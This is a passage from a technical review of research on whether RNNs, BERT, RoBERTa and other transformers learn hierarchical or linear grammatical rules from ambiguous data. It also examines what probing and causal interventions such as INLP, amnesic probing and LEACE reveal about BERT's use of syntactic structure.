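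Part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs comes from the range of values their memory can hold, which has no obvious connection to grammar. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has no such limit, which makes counting words easier. When McCoy and colleagues added a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

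A second task showed that the two successful designs had no general preference for hierarchical rules. In this tense task, which Qin and colleagues later reused, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Every recurrent design that learned the task scored between 0% and 4%. The only network that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks was one whose computations followed each sentence's correct parse tree. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. The same design scored only 5% and 7% with trees that always branched to the right, so it needed the correct trees as well as a tree-shaped structure.

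These scores measure which rule the models learn from ambiguous data, not which rules they are able to learn. When McCoy and colleagues added questions that distinguished the two rules, both the ordinary GRU and the tree network learned to move whichever auxiliary matched the rule in those questions, with 100% accuracy on the first word.

In the 2018 experiment, McCoy and colleagues also probed the networks by training linear classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the encoder's final vector. The classifiers did well on every design except the SRN with attention. They did well even on the LSTMs and GRUs that had moved the wrong auxiliary, so these networks had encoded which auxiliary was the main one but still learned to move the first. In the GRU with attention, classifiers could identify the main auxiliary but did poorly at identifying the fourth word of the sentence. McCoy and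 colleagues suggest that this design may have succeeded because it ignored linear information, not because it encoded hierarchical information better.

### Fine-tuning BERT on four tasks

None of those networks had seen ordinary text before training. Warstadt and Bowman tested whether BERT's pretraining had given it a preference for hierarchical rules. They put a classifier on top of BERT-large and trained both together to sort sentences into two classes. In three tasks, the classes were acceptable and unacceptable sentences. In the fourth, the class depended on whether the verb in a relative clause was in the past tense.

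| Task | Sentences | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question auxiliary | Training | Has the man who is going seen the cat? | Is the man who going has seen the cat? |
| | Test | Has the man seen the cat who is going? | Is the man has seen the cat who going? |
| Reflexive pronoun | Training | The boy that loves himself talks to ladies. | The boy that loves themselves talks to ladies. |
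| | Test | The boy that loves ladies talks to himself. | The boy that loves ladies talks to themselves. |
| Negative polarity | Training | Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs. | Kids who saw any cats won't get the dogs. |
| | Test | Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs. | Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs. |
| Tense | Training | The critic who sang arias praised a lady. | The critic who sings arias praised a lady. |
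| | Test | The critic praised a lady who sang arias. | The critic praised a lady who sings arias. |

"Any" is a negative polarity item, a word that usually needs a negation such as "won't" elsewhere in the sentence. The negation has to c-command it, which roughly means that "any" must be within the phrase that the negation attaches to. In "kids who won't see the cats get any dogs", the negation doesn't c-command "any" because only the negation is inside the relative clause. Reflexive pronouns like "himself" have a similar relationship with the noun they refer to.

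For questions, the linear rule here is to move the last auxiliary, whereas Lin et al. and McCoy et al. tested a "first auxiliary" rule. The training questions come from statements like "the man who is going has seen the cat", in which the main auxiliary is also the last one. The test questions come from statements that end with a relative clause, so the last auxiliary is the wrong one to move.

BERT may have learned from its pretraining text which questions are acceptable, so it could pass the first task by using a rule it already had. The tense task addresses this objection because sorting sentences by the tense of the embedded verb is arbitrary, so BERT is unlikely to have learned to do it before.

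Each task had 10,000 training sentences, and Warstadt and Bowman repeated the training 20 times with different starting weights for the classifier. They scored test sentences in pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the classifier got both sentences right. There are four ways to assign two sentences to two classes, so random guessing gives 25%. A classifier that follows the linear rule gets 0%.

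| Task | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule | Correct pairs over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question auxiliary | The main auxiliary has moved | The last auxiliary has moved | Above 99% in every run |
| Reflexive pronoun | A matching noun c-commands the pronoun | A matching noun comes before it | Median above 92%, best above 99% |
| Tense | The embedded verb is in the past | The first verb is in the past | Median above 99%, two runs between 75% and 90% |
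| Negative polarity | A negation c-commands "any" | A negation comes before "any" | Median near 0%, best 32% |

BERT's results differed greatly from those of the networks trained from scratch, especially in how consistent the runs were on questions. The runs varied more on reflexives. Some got only about half of the test pairs right and tended to follow the linear rule on the rest, but none followed it systematically.

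### Two readings of the negative polarity result

The individual answers don't fit the linear rule, even though a score near 0% seems to indicate it. If BERT had learned "a negation comes before 'any'", it would have accepted both test sentences, because "won't" comes before "any" in both. Instead, the six of 20 runs that treated the test pairs consistently put "kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" in the same class as the acceptable training sentence, and "kids who won't see any cats get the dogs" in the other class.

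A linear rule, "'any' is near the end of the sentence", would produce this pattern. So would a hierarchical rule, "'any' is in the main clause", although it isn't the rule of English. Both rules fit every training example in the table and get every test pair backwards. The result therefore shows that BERT failed to learn the intended rule, but not that it preferred a linear one.

If the relative clause moved to the end, the two rules would put the same sentence in opposite classes. In "kids won't get any dogs who saw the cats", "any" is in the main clause but far from the end. In "kids get the dogs who won't see any cats", "any" is near the end but in the relative clause.

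Warstadt and Bowman also point out that people often process the unacceptable test sentences, such as "kids who won't see the cats get any dogs", as if they were grammatical, so this may have been a poor task for detecting a human-like preference.

### The 5% estimate

BERT could have passed three tasks by following surface rules that happened to give the right answers. Warstadt and Bowman estimate how likely this is by assuming that an arbitrary surface rule is equally likely to produce any of the four ways of classifying a test pair. The chance of an accidental success is then 1/4 per task. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least three successes in four is:

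P = 4 · (1/4)³ · (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256 ≈ 5%

The result depends heavily on the 1/4 chance per task. If a classifier usually puts one sentence of each pair in each class, only two outcomes are possible, so the chance per task is 1/2 and the total rises to 31%. The chance could also be lower than 1/4, because the test sentences were built so that the most obvious linear rule fails. At 1/8, the total is only 0.7%.

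The example pairs also give reason to doubt the assumption of independence. In the tense task, the verb right after "who" gives the correct class for both training and test sentences ("who sang" or "who sings"). In the question task, the word after "who" shows whether a sentence is acceptable, since "who is" is fine and "who going" isn't. Warstadt and Bowman noticed that an auxiliary after "who" could be a clue, so they added acceptable questions without one, like "Has the man who went seen the cat?". But a slightly broader version of the clue still works, because "went" can follow "who" without an auxiliary and "going" can't.

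If the same rule, checking the word after "who", determined the results on both tasks, their successes would count as one coincidence. If that coincidence and success on each of the other two tasks still had a 1/4 chance, the probability of at least three successes would be 1/4 · (1 − (3/4)²) = 7/64, or about 11%.

A surface rule also solves the reflexive examples, since the acceptable sentence in all four is the one whose pronoun matches the first noun, "boy". The test was designed to exclude a different linear rule. The full dataset may contain sentences that rule out some of these shortcuts, and BERT may not have used any of them. But simple shortcuts fit the printed examples of all three tasks that BERT passed, so 1/4 seems unrealistic as the chance of accidental success.

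The 5% is also the probability of getting such a result if BERT uses surface rules, not the probability that BERT uses surface rules given the result. Warstadt and Bowman present their conclusion as likely and ask for evidence from more kinds of sentences.

Attributing the preference to pretraining also requires knowing what the same network would do without it. Warstadt and Bowman left that comparison to future work and relied instead on McCoy and colleagues' 2018 results, saying that five of the six designs preferred the linear rule. That overstates the earlier finding, since the two SRN designs had little preference either way. All six designs also generated questions instead of classifying them, and none was a transformer.

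### How pretraining changes the preference

Warstadt and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly by varying the amount. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base.

The Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) combines four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". Every training sentence for this task has both features or neither, while every test sentence has exactly one.

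The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it shows no preference. If a model makes errors equally often in both classes of a balanced test set, the score equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5.

Nine control tasks, one for each feature, tested whether a model could learn the feature when no other feature competed with it. Most models did almost perfectly, even those trained on little text. The main exceptions were models trained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two linguistic features: whether a sentence contains an adjective and whether it has a particular verb construction. The analysis left out results for features that a model had failed to learn.

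On the ambiguous tasks, every model except RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface features. The table shows what share of disambiguating sentences in the training set was enough to change this.

| Words in pretraining | Share of disambiguating sentences at which the linguistic features start to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change is still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
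| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Often none, but surface features still win in many runs |

The gap between the control tasks and the ambiguous tasks is the most useful result. Models learned to represent linguistic features from relatively little text, but tended to use them only after training on far more. Finding a feature in a model's embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the model will use it when fine-tuned.

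The preference also depended on the competing features. The models rarely relied on sentence length, even without disambiguating examples, but strongly favored capitalization. In the task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalization, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences among 10,000 to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

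BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, which falls between the last two rows of the table, so the MSGS results don't clearly show what BERT would do. RoBERTa-base was trained on more text than the other models and also on more kinds of text, including news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. Most of the surface features also have little to do with the choice between a linear and a hierarchical rule. For example, a model that relies on irregular verbs rather than capital letters prefers a linguistic feature, but it doesn't necessarily prefer hierarchical rules.

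### The training objective

More recent work suggests that transformers have no fixed preference for hierarchical or linear rules. The same network can learn either, depending on its training objective, data and random seed.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on five ambiguous tasks, including questions in English and German. Of the five training objectives they compared, only language modeling, in which a network predicts every word of the text from the words before it, led to high scores on all five generalization sets. On English questions and tense, it averaged roughly 75% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

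The objective closest to BERT's was cloze completion, in which the network fills in missing words. No cloze run reached 100% on any generalization set, and changing the number of layers, attention heads or dimensions didn't make cloze completion match language modeling on English questions. Ahuja and colleagues masked only the places where an auxiliary could go, because masking random words, as in BERT's training, had worked badly even on familiar sentences. Their networks therefore predicted only a few words per sentence, while BERT's pretraining eventually covers words of every kind.

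This is consistent with Warstadt and Bowman's results, because BERT had already learned from billions of words that include many disambiguating sentences, whereas these networks saw only an artificial language. The result also makes it more likely that BERT's preference comes from the text it was trained on rather than from the task of filling in blanks.

Ahuja and colleagues think that language modeling helps because the network has to predict the whole sentence, not only the moved auxiliary. A hierarchical grammar may be the simpler description of the whole sentence, even if "move the first auxiliary" is the simpler rule for questions alone. To support this, they compared how well hierarchical and linear grammars balance simplicity against fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the better balance, but not in a case where the linear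 grammar had it.

Ahuja and colleagues also found that a single network can contain both the hierarchical and the linear rule. They took a network partway through training that scored 30% on the generalization set, and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. One selection of heads scored 100% on that set, and another scored 0% while remaining perfect on familiar sentences. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so the selection alone didn't create the rules. They could still find both selections late in training, when the full network mostly followed the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 in the training set, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear rule.

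### Data and random seeds

Training data can affect which rule a network learns even when it contains no disambiguating questions. Qin and colleagues had found that networks need to copy sentences with relative clauses on the subject to learn the hierarchical rule, and they saw a similar effect in the tense task. When only 5% of the training sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, most of the 50 runs scored below chance on test sentences where a prepositional phrase separated the two. When that share rose to 50%, most runs learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds of sentence.

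They also measured accuracy every 2,000 steps during training. Some runs settled at either 0% or 100% on the generalization set, so each was applying a single rule. In other runs, accuracy on that set kept swinging between high and low, even though accuracy on familiar sentences stayed at 100%. An intermediate score may therefore come from a run that stopped mid-swing. Reporting each seed's accuracy at several points in training would reveal this.

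Li and colleagues found the same division among 79 transformers trained on ambiguous questions, with one cluster of linear networks and one of hierarchical networks. A network's attention patterns on the ambiguous sentences alone could predict its cluster. In their experiment with parentheses, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed networks with two layers towards the nesting rule and networks with one or three layers towards counting. A general preference for simple solutions therefore doesn't determine which rule a network learns, because which rule is simpler depends on the network.

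Ordinary text gives weaker results than these artificial languages. Yang and colleagues' transformers barely beat guessing on questions after training on 10 to 50 million words of child-scale text, and did no better with 100 million words, scoring 52%. Transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 60%, and GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%. As in MSGS, much more text went with a stronger result, but GPT-2's training text wasn't filtered to remove disambiguating questions, so its score doesn't show how it would have generalized without them.

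### Evidence from another language

If a network learns a general preference for hierarchical rules, evidence from one language should help it in another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested this with verb agreement. They first trained a small GPT-2 model on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in one language. In one condition, half of the sentences came from a set with evidence for the hierarchical rule, such as a noun between the subject and its verb. In the other, they removed such sentences. They then froze the model's layers and trained the rest of it on English text without such evidence.

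The main benchmark, CLAMS, consists of pairs of generated sentences that differ in whether the verb agrees with its subject. The table shows the percentage of English pairs for which the model preferred the correct sentence, averaged over three seeds. Random guessing would score 50%.

| First language | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 |
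| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 0.5 |

The gains from other languages are small, and even the best of those models scored under 55%. On a second benchmark, MultiBLiMP, which uses natural sentences, English gained 8.5 points, Japanese 2.0 and Russian 0.6, but German lost 2.5. MultiBLiMP has far fewer sentences, and only the English gain was clearly different from zero.

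Shared vocabulary mattered more than shared grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the English-to-English experiment with new token numbers in the second stage, so that even "the" became an unfamiliar token. The grammar was identical, but the gain on CLAMS fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. When the two stages shared 1,000 tokens, the gain was 5.8 points.

This suggests that the models' preference was tied to particular words rather than to an abstract expectation about language. Another possible explanation is that 50 million tokens weren't enough to fit an entirely new vocabulary to the frozen layers, since the model could only adjust its word vectors in the second stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to ordinary multilingual training, where all the weights change together.

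### Architecture

McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a hierarchical preference may require a network built around correct parse trees. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found a weaker requirement. They gave transformers a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Parsing programs use stacks to track phrases that have begun but not ended. The networks learned to use the stack from the sentences alone, without parse trees.

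The most successful version had a nondeterministic stack, which can follow many possible parses at once. On English questions, it gave the entire correct question an average probability of 32%, compared with typically 0% for earlier networks without parse trees. An ordinary transformer of the same size usually predicted the main auxiliary as the first word, but when DuSell and Cotterell scored the whole output, it gave a higher probability to the question produced by the linear rule. Scoring only the first word, as most of these studies do, can therefore make a network look more hierarchical than it is.

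Adding a stack didn't produce a hierarchical preference on every task. In a version of the tense task, the transformer with a nondeterministic stack did better than the models it was compared with but still tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. McCoy and colleagues' tree network followed the hierarchical rule on both questions and tense, so correct parse trees still help more than a stack.

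Built-in help has also been less effective on more natural text. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds on models trained on 10 million words: initial training on strings of nested brackets, attention guided by parse trees, and a short memory that lengthened during training. These improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with questions and the other constructions used in poverty of the stimulus arguments.

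## Checking whether BERT uses the structure

A high probe score shows that an experimenter can find a feature in BERT's embeddings, but BERT's own predictions may not depend on it. Suppose the first number in an embedding is 1 for a main auxiliary and −1 for an embedded one. A probe can then separate the two perfectly. But if the next layer multiplies that number by zero, the number has no effect on BERT's predictions.

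A trained network can easily contain features it doesn't use. A feature used in a lower layer may persist in higher layers that don't use it, or a feature may accompany another one that the network does use.

To test whether BERT uses the structure, an experimenter changes the embedding at one layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares BERT's predictions before and after. Removing a feature that BERT uses should make its predictions worse, but so would almost any other damage to the embedding. Altering the feature is a stricter test because BERT should then make a particular mistake if it follows the hierarchical rule.

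### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, ran a test of this kind on BERT. In "the skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" belongs to the main clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT uses that information, an embedding that wrongly places the verb inside the relative clause should shift its prediction towards "are", which agrees with "officers". The experiment had four steps:

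1. Generate 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, and train linear classifiers to tell words inside the clause from words outside it. Control sentences without relative clauses use nearly the same words. "Book" is inside the clause in "my cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside any such clause in "my cousin liked the book and hated movies". All verbs are in the past tense, so the classifiers can't pick up on singular and plural verb forms.
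2. Take the direction in the embeddings that the first classifier uses, remove it, and train another classifier on what is left. This method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), gave eight directions at right angles to each other, out of 768 dimensions.
3. Hide the main verb of a test sentence and run BERT up to a chosen layer. Change the embedding at the hidden position along those eight directions only.
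4. Run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If w₁ to w₈ are the directions, each of length 1, and h₀ is the part of the embedding h that lies along none of them, the two altered embeddings are:

inside = h₀ + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

outside = h₀ − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

Ravfogel and colleagues set α to 4. An embedding with −0.5 along one direction therefore gets 2 in the "inside" version and −2 in the "outside" version. They measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the total for "is" and "are". These are the results for BERT-base:

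| Alteration | Test sentences | Expected error | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | The two nouns differ in number | Rises | Up 14 points, at layer 7 |
| Outside | The two nouns differ in number | Falls | Down 2 points, at layer 6, with overlapping error bars |
| Outside | Same, but only those BERT first got wrong | Falls | Down 16 points, at layer 6 |
| Either | The nouns match, or there is no relative clause | No change | No significant change |

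Eight random directions produced very small changes, which didn't follow the expected pattern. The "outside" version could help only a little on the full set, because BERT's average error was already only 8%.

The 14-point rise brought the average error to about 22%, so BERT still usually favoured the correct verb. Either the eight directions capture only part of what BERT encodes about the clause, or BERT has other ways to find the subject.

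The alterations had the expected effects only in the middle layers, 5 to 8 in BERT-base and 12 to 17 in BERT-large. A probe distinguished inside from outside with over 90% accuracy at every layer of BERT-base, including layers 9 to 12, where changing this information did not have the effect on agreement that the grammar predicts.

A likely reason is that BERT's embedding of the verb already contains its number by then. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) removed information about singular and plural from BERT-base's embeddings. This reduced agreement accuracy only up to layer 8 when the information was removed from the subject, and only after layer 9 when it was removed from the hidden verb. Once the verb's embedding contains the right number, BERT can choose between "is" and "are" without using information about which clause the verb is in.

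Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT uses a partly general feature rather than a separate one for each construction. But the rival rule that rejects any auxiliary inside a relative clause relies on this feature too. The experiment therefore supports Lin and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes hierarchical information, but it doesn't confirm that BERT marks the main auxiliary as such.

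Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tried to alter a whole parse. In "the woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", "was" fits if "the dog" starts a new clause, and "were" fits if the woman saw both the boy and the dog. They adjusted BERT-large's embeddings until a probe recovered one parse or the other, then checked which verb BERT preferred. BERT's predictions appeared to depend on the parse. The predictions of a version fine-tuned to answer questions did not, although probes recovered parse trees well from that version too. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* cautions that the effects Tucker and colleagues found were not robust across models or probes.

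### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed features instead of altering them. They applied INLP until a linear classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how often BERT-base still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives accuracies in percent for the last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

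| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
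| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing the boundaries did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction had a magnitude of only about 0.09 (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, since the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that BERT may not use a feature that probes can find, because one clear case is enough to show this is possible.

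BERT does seem to use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed information about where phrases start or end from lower layers, predictions suffered most at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. These are among the layers where Ravfogel and colleagues could change agreement.

The layer where a feature is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it matters most. For hidden words, removing information about basic parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could identify the parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Lin and colleagues' curves show where a simple probe finds the main auxiliary, so they don't reliably show where BERT uses it.

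### What an intervention can damage

For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional representations. Removing that many random directions was almost as harmful, so little of the damage was specific to grammar. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 74%.

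*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with two methods that change the embeddings less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction between that label's average embedding and the average for all the other labels. LEACE is designed to remove all linear information about a property with little other change to the embeddings. Both methods removed 12 to 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, with the result for removing random directions in brackets.

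| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three tests. The gentler methods still show that BERT uses all three properties, but removing grammatical relations lowers BERT's score by 7 to 15 points instead of the 87 that Elazar and colleagues reported. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't repeat the tests on phrase boundaries because the data weren't available.

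Ravfogel and colleagues also used INLP, but they changed only eight directions, and changing random directions had little effect, so general damage can't explain their result. When they made the change larger by raising α to 8, errors also increased somewhat in sentences without a relative clause, perhaps because the altered embeddings no longer resembled those BERT normally produces.

An intervention can also remove the wrong feature. This is a particular danger with a probe trained on ambiguous sentences, because its direction mixes the hierarchical and linear features. In the two-number illustration with h = 2 and l = 1, gradient descent gives the probe weights proportional to (2, 1). Removing that direction from an embedding e gives:

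e − [(w · e) / (w · w)] w

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "will" in "the cat will sleep" | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep" | (2, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| "can" in the same sentence | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) |

The feature seems to be gone from the training sentence, where "will" now looks like any other word, but "will" and "can" are still easy to tell apart in the test sentence. If BERT's predictions didn't change, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the hierarchical feature. Repeating the removal wouldn't help, because the ambiguous sentences contain nothing more for a classifier to find. The directions have to come from disambiguating sentences, much as Ravfogel and colleagues used words from inside and outside the clause in the same sentence.

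These methods also remove only the information that a linear classifier can detect. Later layers may recover the information that remains, so finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding a predicted change.

### Attention weights

Lin and colleagues didn't alter BERT's embeddings, but in a second study they examined its attention weights. If BERT-base tracks which noun a verb agrees with, they reasoned, the verb's position should give more attention to the subject than to a distractor. They measured this with a confusion score. For a sentence with one distractor, it is:

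confusion = −log₂ [ a(subject) / (a(subject) + a(distractor)) ]

Here a(subject) is the attention weight from the verb to the subject, averaged over the 12 heads in a layer, and a(distractor) is the same average for the other noun. If all the attention to the two nouns goes to the subject, the score is −log₂ 1 = 0. An even split gives −log₂ ½ = 1.

They generated 10,000 sentences of each type and averaged the scores over all layers. The last column shows each average score converted back into a share of attention.

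| Example | Confusion | Subject's share |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51% |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52% |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55% |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57% |

All four scores are close to an even split, though the grammar allows only one answer. The small differences go in the direction grammar suggests. In a regression, putting the distractor in a relative clause lowered confusion by 0.12, and giving it the same number as the subject raised confusion by 0.03. Distance alone would predict the opposite effect for relative clauses, because they put the subject farther from the verb while the distractor stays next to it.

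Confusion also fell by about 0.06 per layer, so for sentences like "the cat near the dogs does sleep", the subject's share rose from roughly 40% in the first layer to 65% in the last. Results were less encouraging for pronouns like "himself". "Himself" can't refer to a noun inside a relative clause, but adding such a noun raised confusion almost as much as adding one it could refer to (0.57 against 0.60 when the genders matched). Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT lacks the sharp sensitivity to structure that people show with such pronouns.

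Averaging over heads can hide a single head that picks out the subject. Suppose every head gives the same total attention to the two nouns, but one head gives all of it to the subject while the other 11 split it evenly. The subject's share is then (1 + 11 × 0.5) / 12 = 54%, for a confusion score of 0.88. A layer with one perfect head would therefore have as high a confusion score as BERT does here.

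A more basic problem is that attention weights don't show what information moves between words or whether it affects the prediction. Information can also travel indirectly, through other words. Lasri and colleagues tested this by cutting attention in BERT-base across ranges of layers. Agreement accuracy fell by only about 10% when they blocked the verb from attending to the subject, but by up to about 40% when they blocked every word from doing so. Much of the information about the subject's number therefore reaches the verb through other words, and the confusion score can't detect this.

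### How well BERT handles agreement

An intervention is easiest to interpret if BERT already performs the task well. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested whether it does by hiding a verb and comparing BERT's scores for the correct and incorrect forms.

| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, with one to four misleading nouns | 96–97% | 96–97% |
| Real sentences with their content words swapped at random | 83% | 80% |
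| Generated, with a prepositional phrase before the verb | 85% | 85% |
| Generated, with a relative clause beginning with "that" before the verb | 84–89% | 85% |

People in an earlier study scored 85 to 88% on the generated sentences, although the tests differed too much for an exact comparison. BERT also saw the words after the verb. Goldberg had expected an attention-based network to fail, and called the results remarkably good.

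*Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted from paying attention* (Chaves and Richter, 2021) found that this ability was less reliable than it looked. Chaves and Richter put the subject directly before the verb and added irrelevant clauses in front, as in "the engineers handling the asbestos removals from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset". BERT always got "the lawyer ___ upset" right on its own. With the extra clauses, BERT-large still handled "is" and "was" well but did not reliably prefer the singular forms of verbs such as "become" and "look".

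They also tested sentences in which several clauses separate the subject from its verb. In the hardest ones, BERT-large chose the right form of "be" 80% of the time, compared with 50 to 68% for five other verbs. A GPT-2 model of similar size scored 100% on "be" and 72 to 100% on the others. The 52 people who took the same test scored 77%, but that figure covers only "be", so it isn't clear how BERT compares with people on the other verbs.

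Chaves and Richter suggest word frequency may be the reason, since the sequence of "said", a subject and "is" occurs 100 to 1,000 times more often than the same sequence with "seems". A learner that had mastered the rule would apply it to any verb. This also limits what the relative-clause intervention can show, because Ravfogel and colleagues tested only "is" and "are", forms of the verb BERT handles best.

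### Comparing 32 models

If probe scores reflected grammatical ability, models with higher probe scores should do better on grammatical tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model, including the structural probe, and measured how many grammatical links the probes recovered. They compared this with how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs.

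None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. The structural probe did best, explaining about 5% of the differences between models after adjustment (p = 0.12). Among the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the syntactic probes significantly predicted accuracy only on agreement between pronouns such as "himself" and their nouns. This result may be a coincidence, because a control probe designed to have nothing to do with syntax also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. The control probe had learned only how similar words are in a ready-made set of word vectors.

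The researchers' conclusion that probe accuracy "does not at all predict" performance on such tests is too strong for the structural probe. Its result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. A moderate relationship is still possible, though it would be too weak to judge an individual model's grammar from its probe score.

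The comparison can't show whether a model uses the structure that a probe finds in it. Two models could rely equally on the same feature and make verbs agree with their subjects equally well, but store the feature in forms that a linear probe decodes with different accuracy. Their probe scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to their grammar. The 32 models included RoBERTa but not BERT, and the study didn't include interventions.

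The researchers also compared sentences within each model. They found only 8 of the 67 sets in which at least five models had significantly better parses, on average, for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong. This comparison is closer to the question about BERT, but each BLiMP set comes from a template, so its sentences may have differed too little in structure for parse quality to matter.

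Whether probes do better than behavioural tests also depends on the construction. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes judging each sentence against a fixed threshold generally did worse than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. On some BLiMP sets, however, probing did better in nearly all models.

Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their review. Models handled some grammatical phenomena much better than others, but probing studies succeeded about equally often on all of them. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding the syntactic information they looked for. Only 19% of the studies in the whole review intervened on a model to test whether it used that information.
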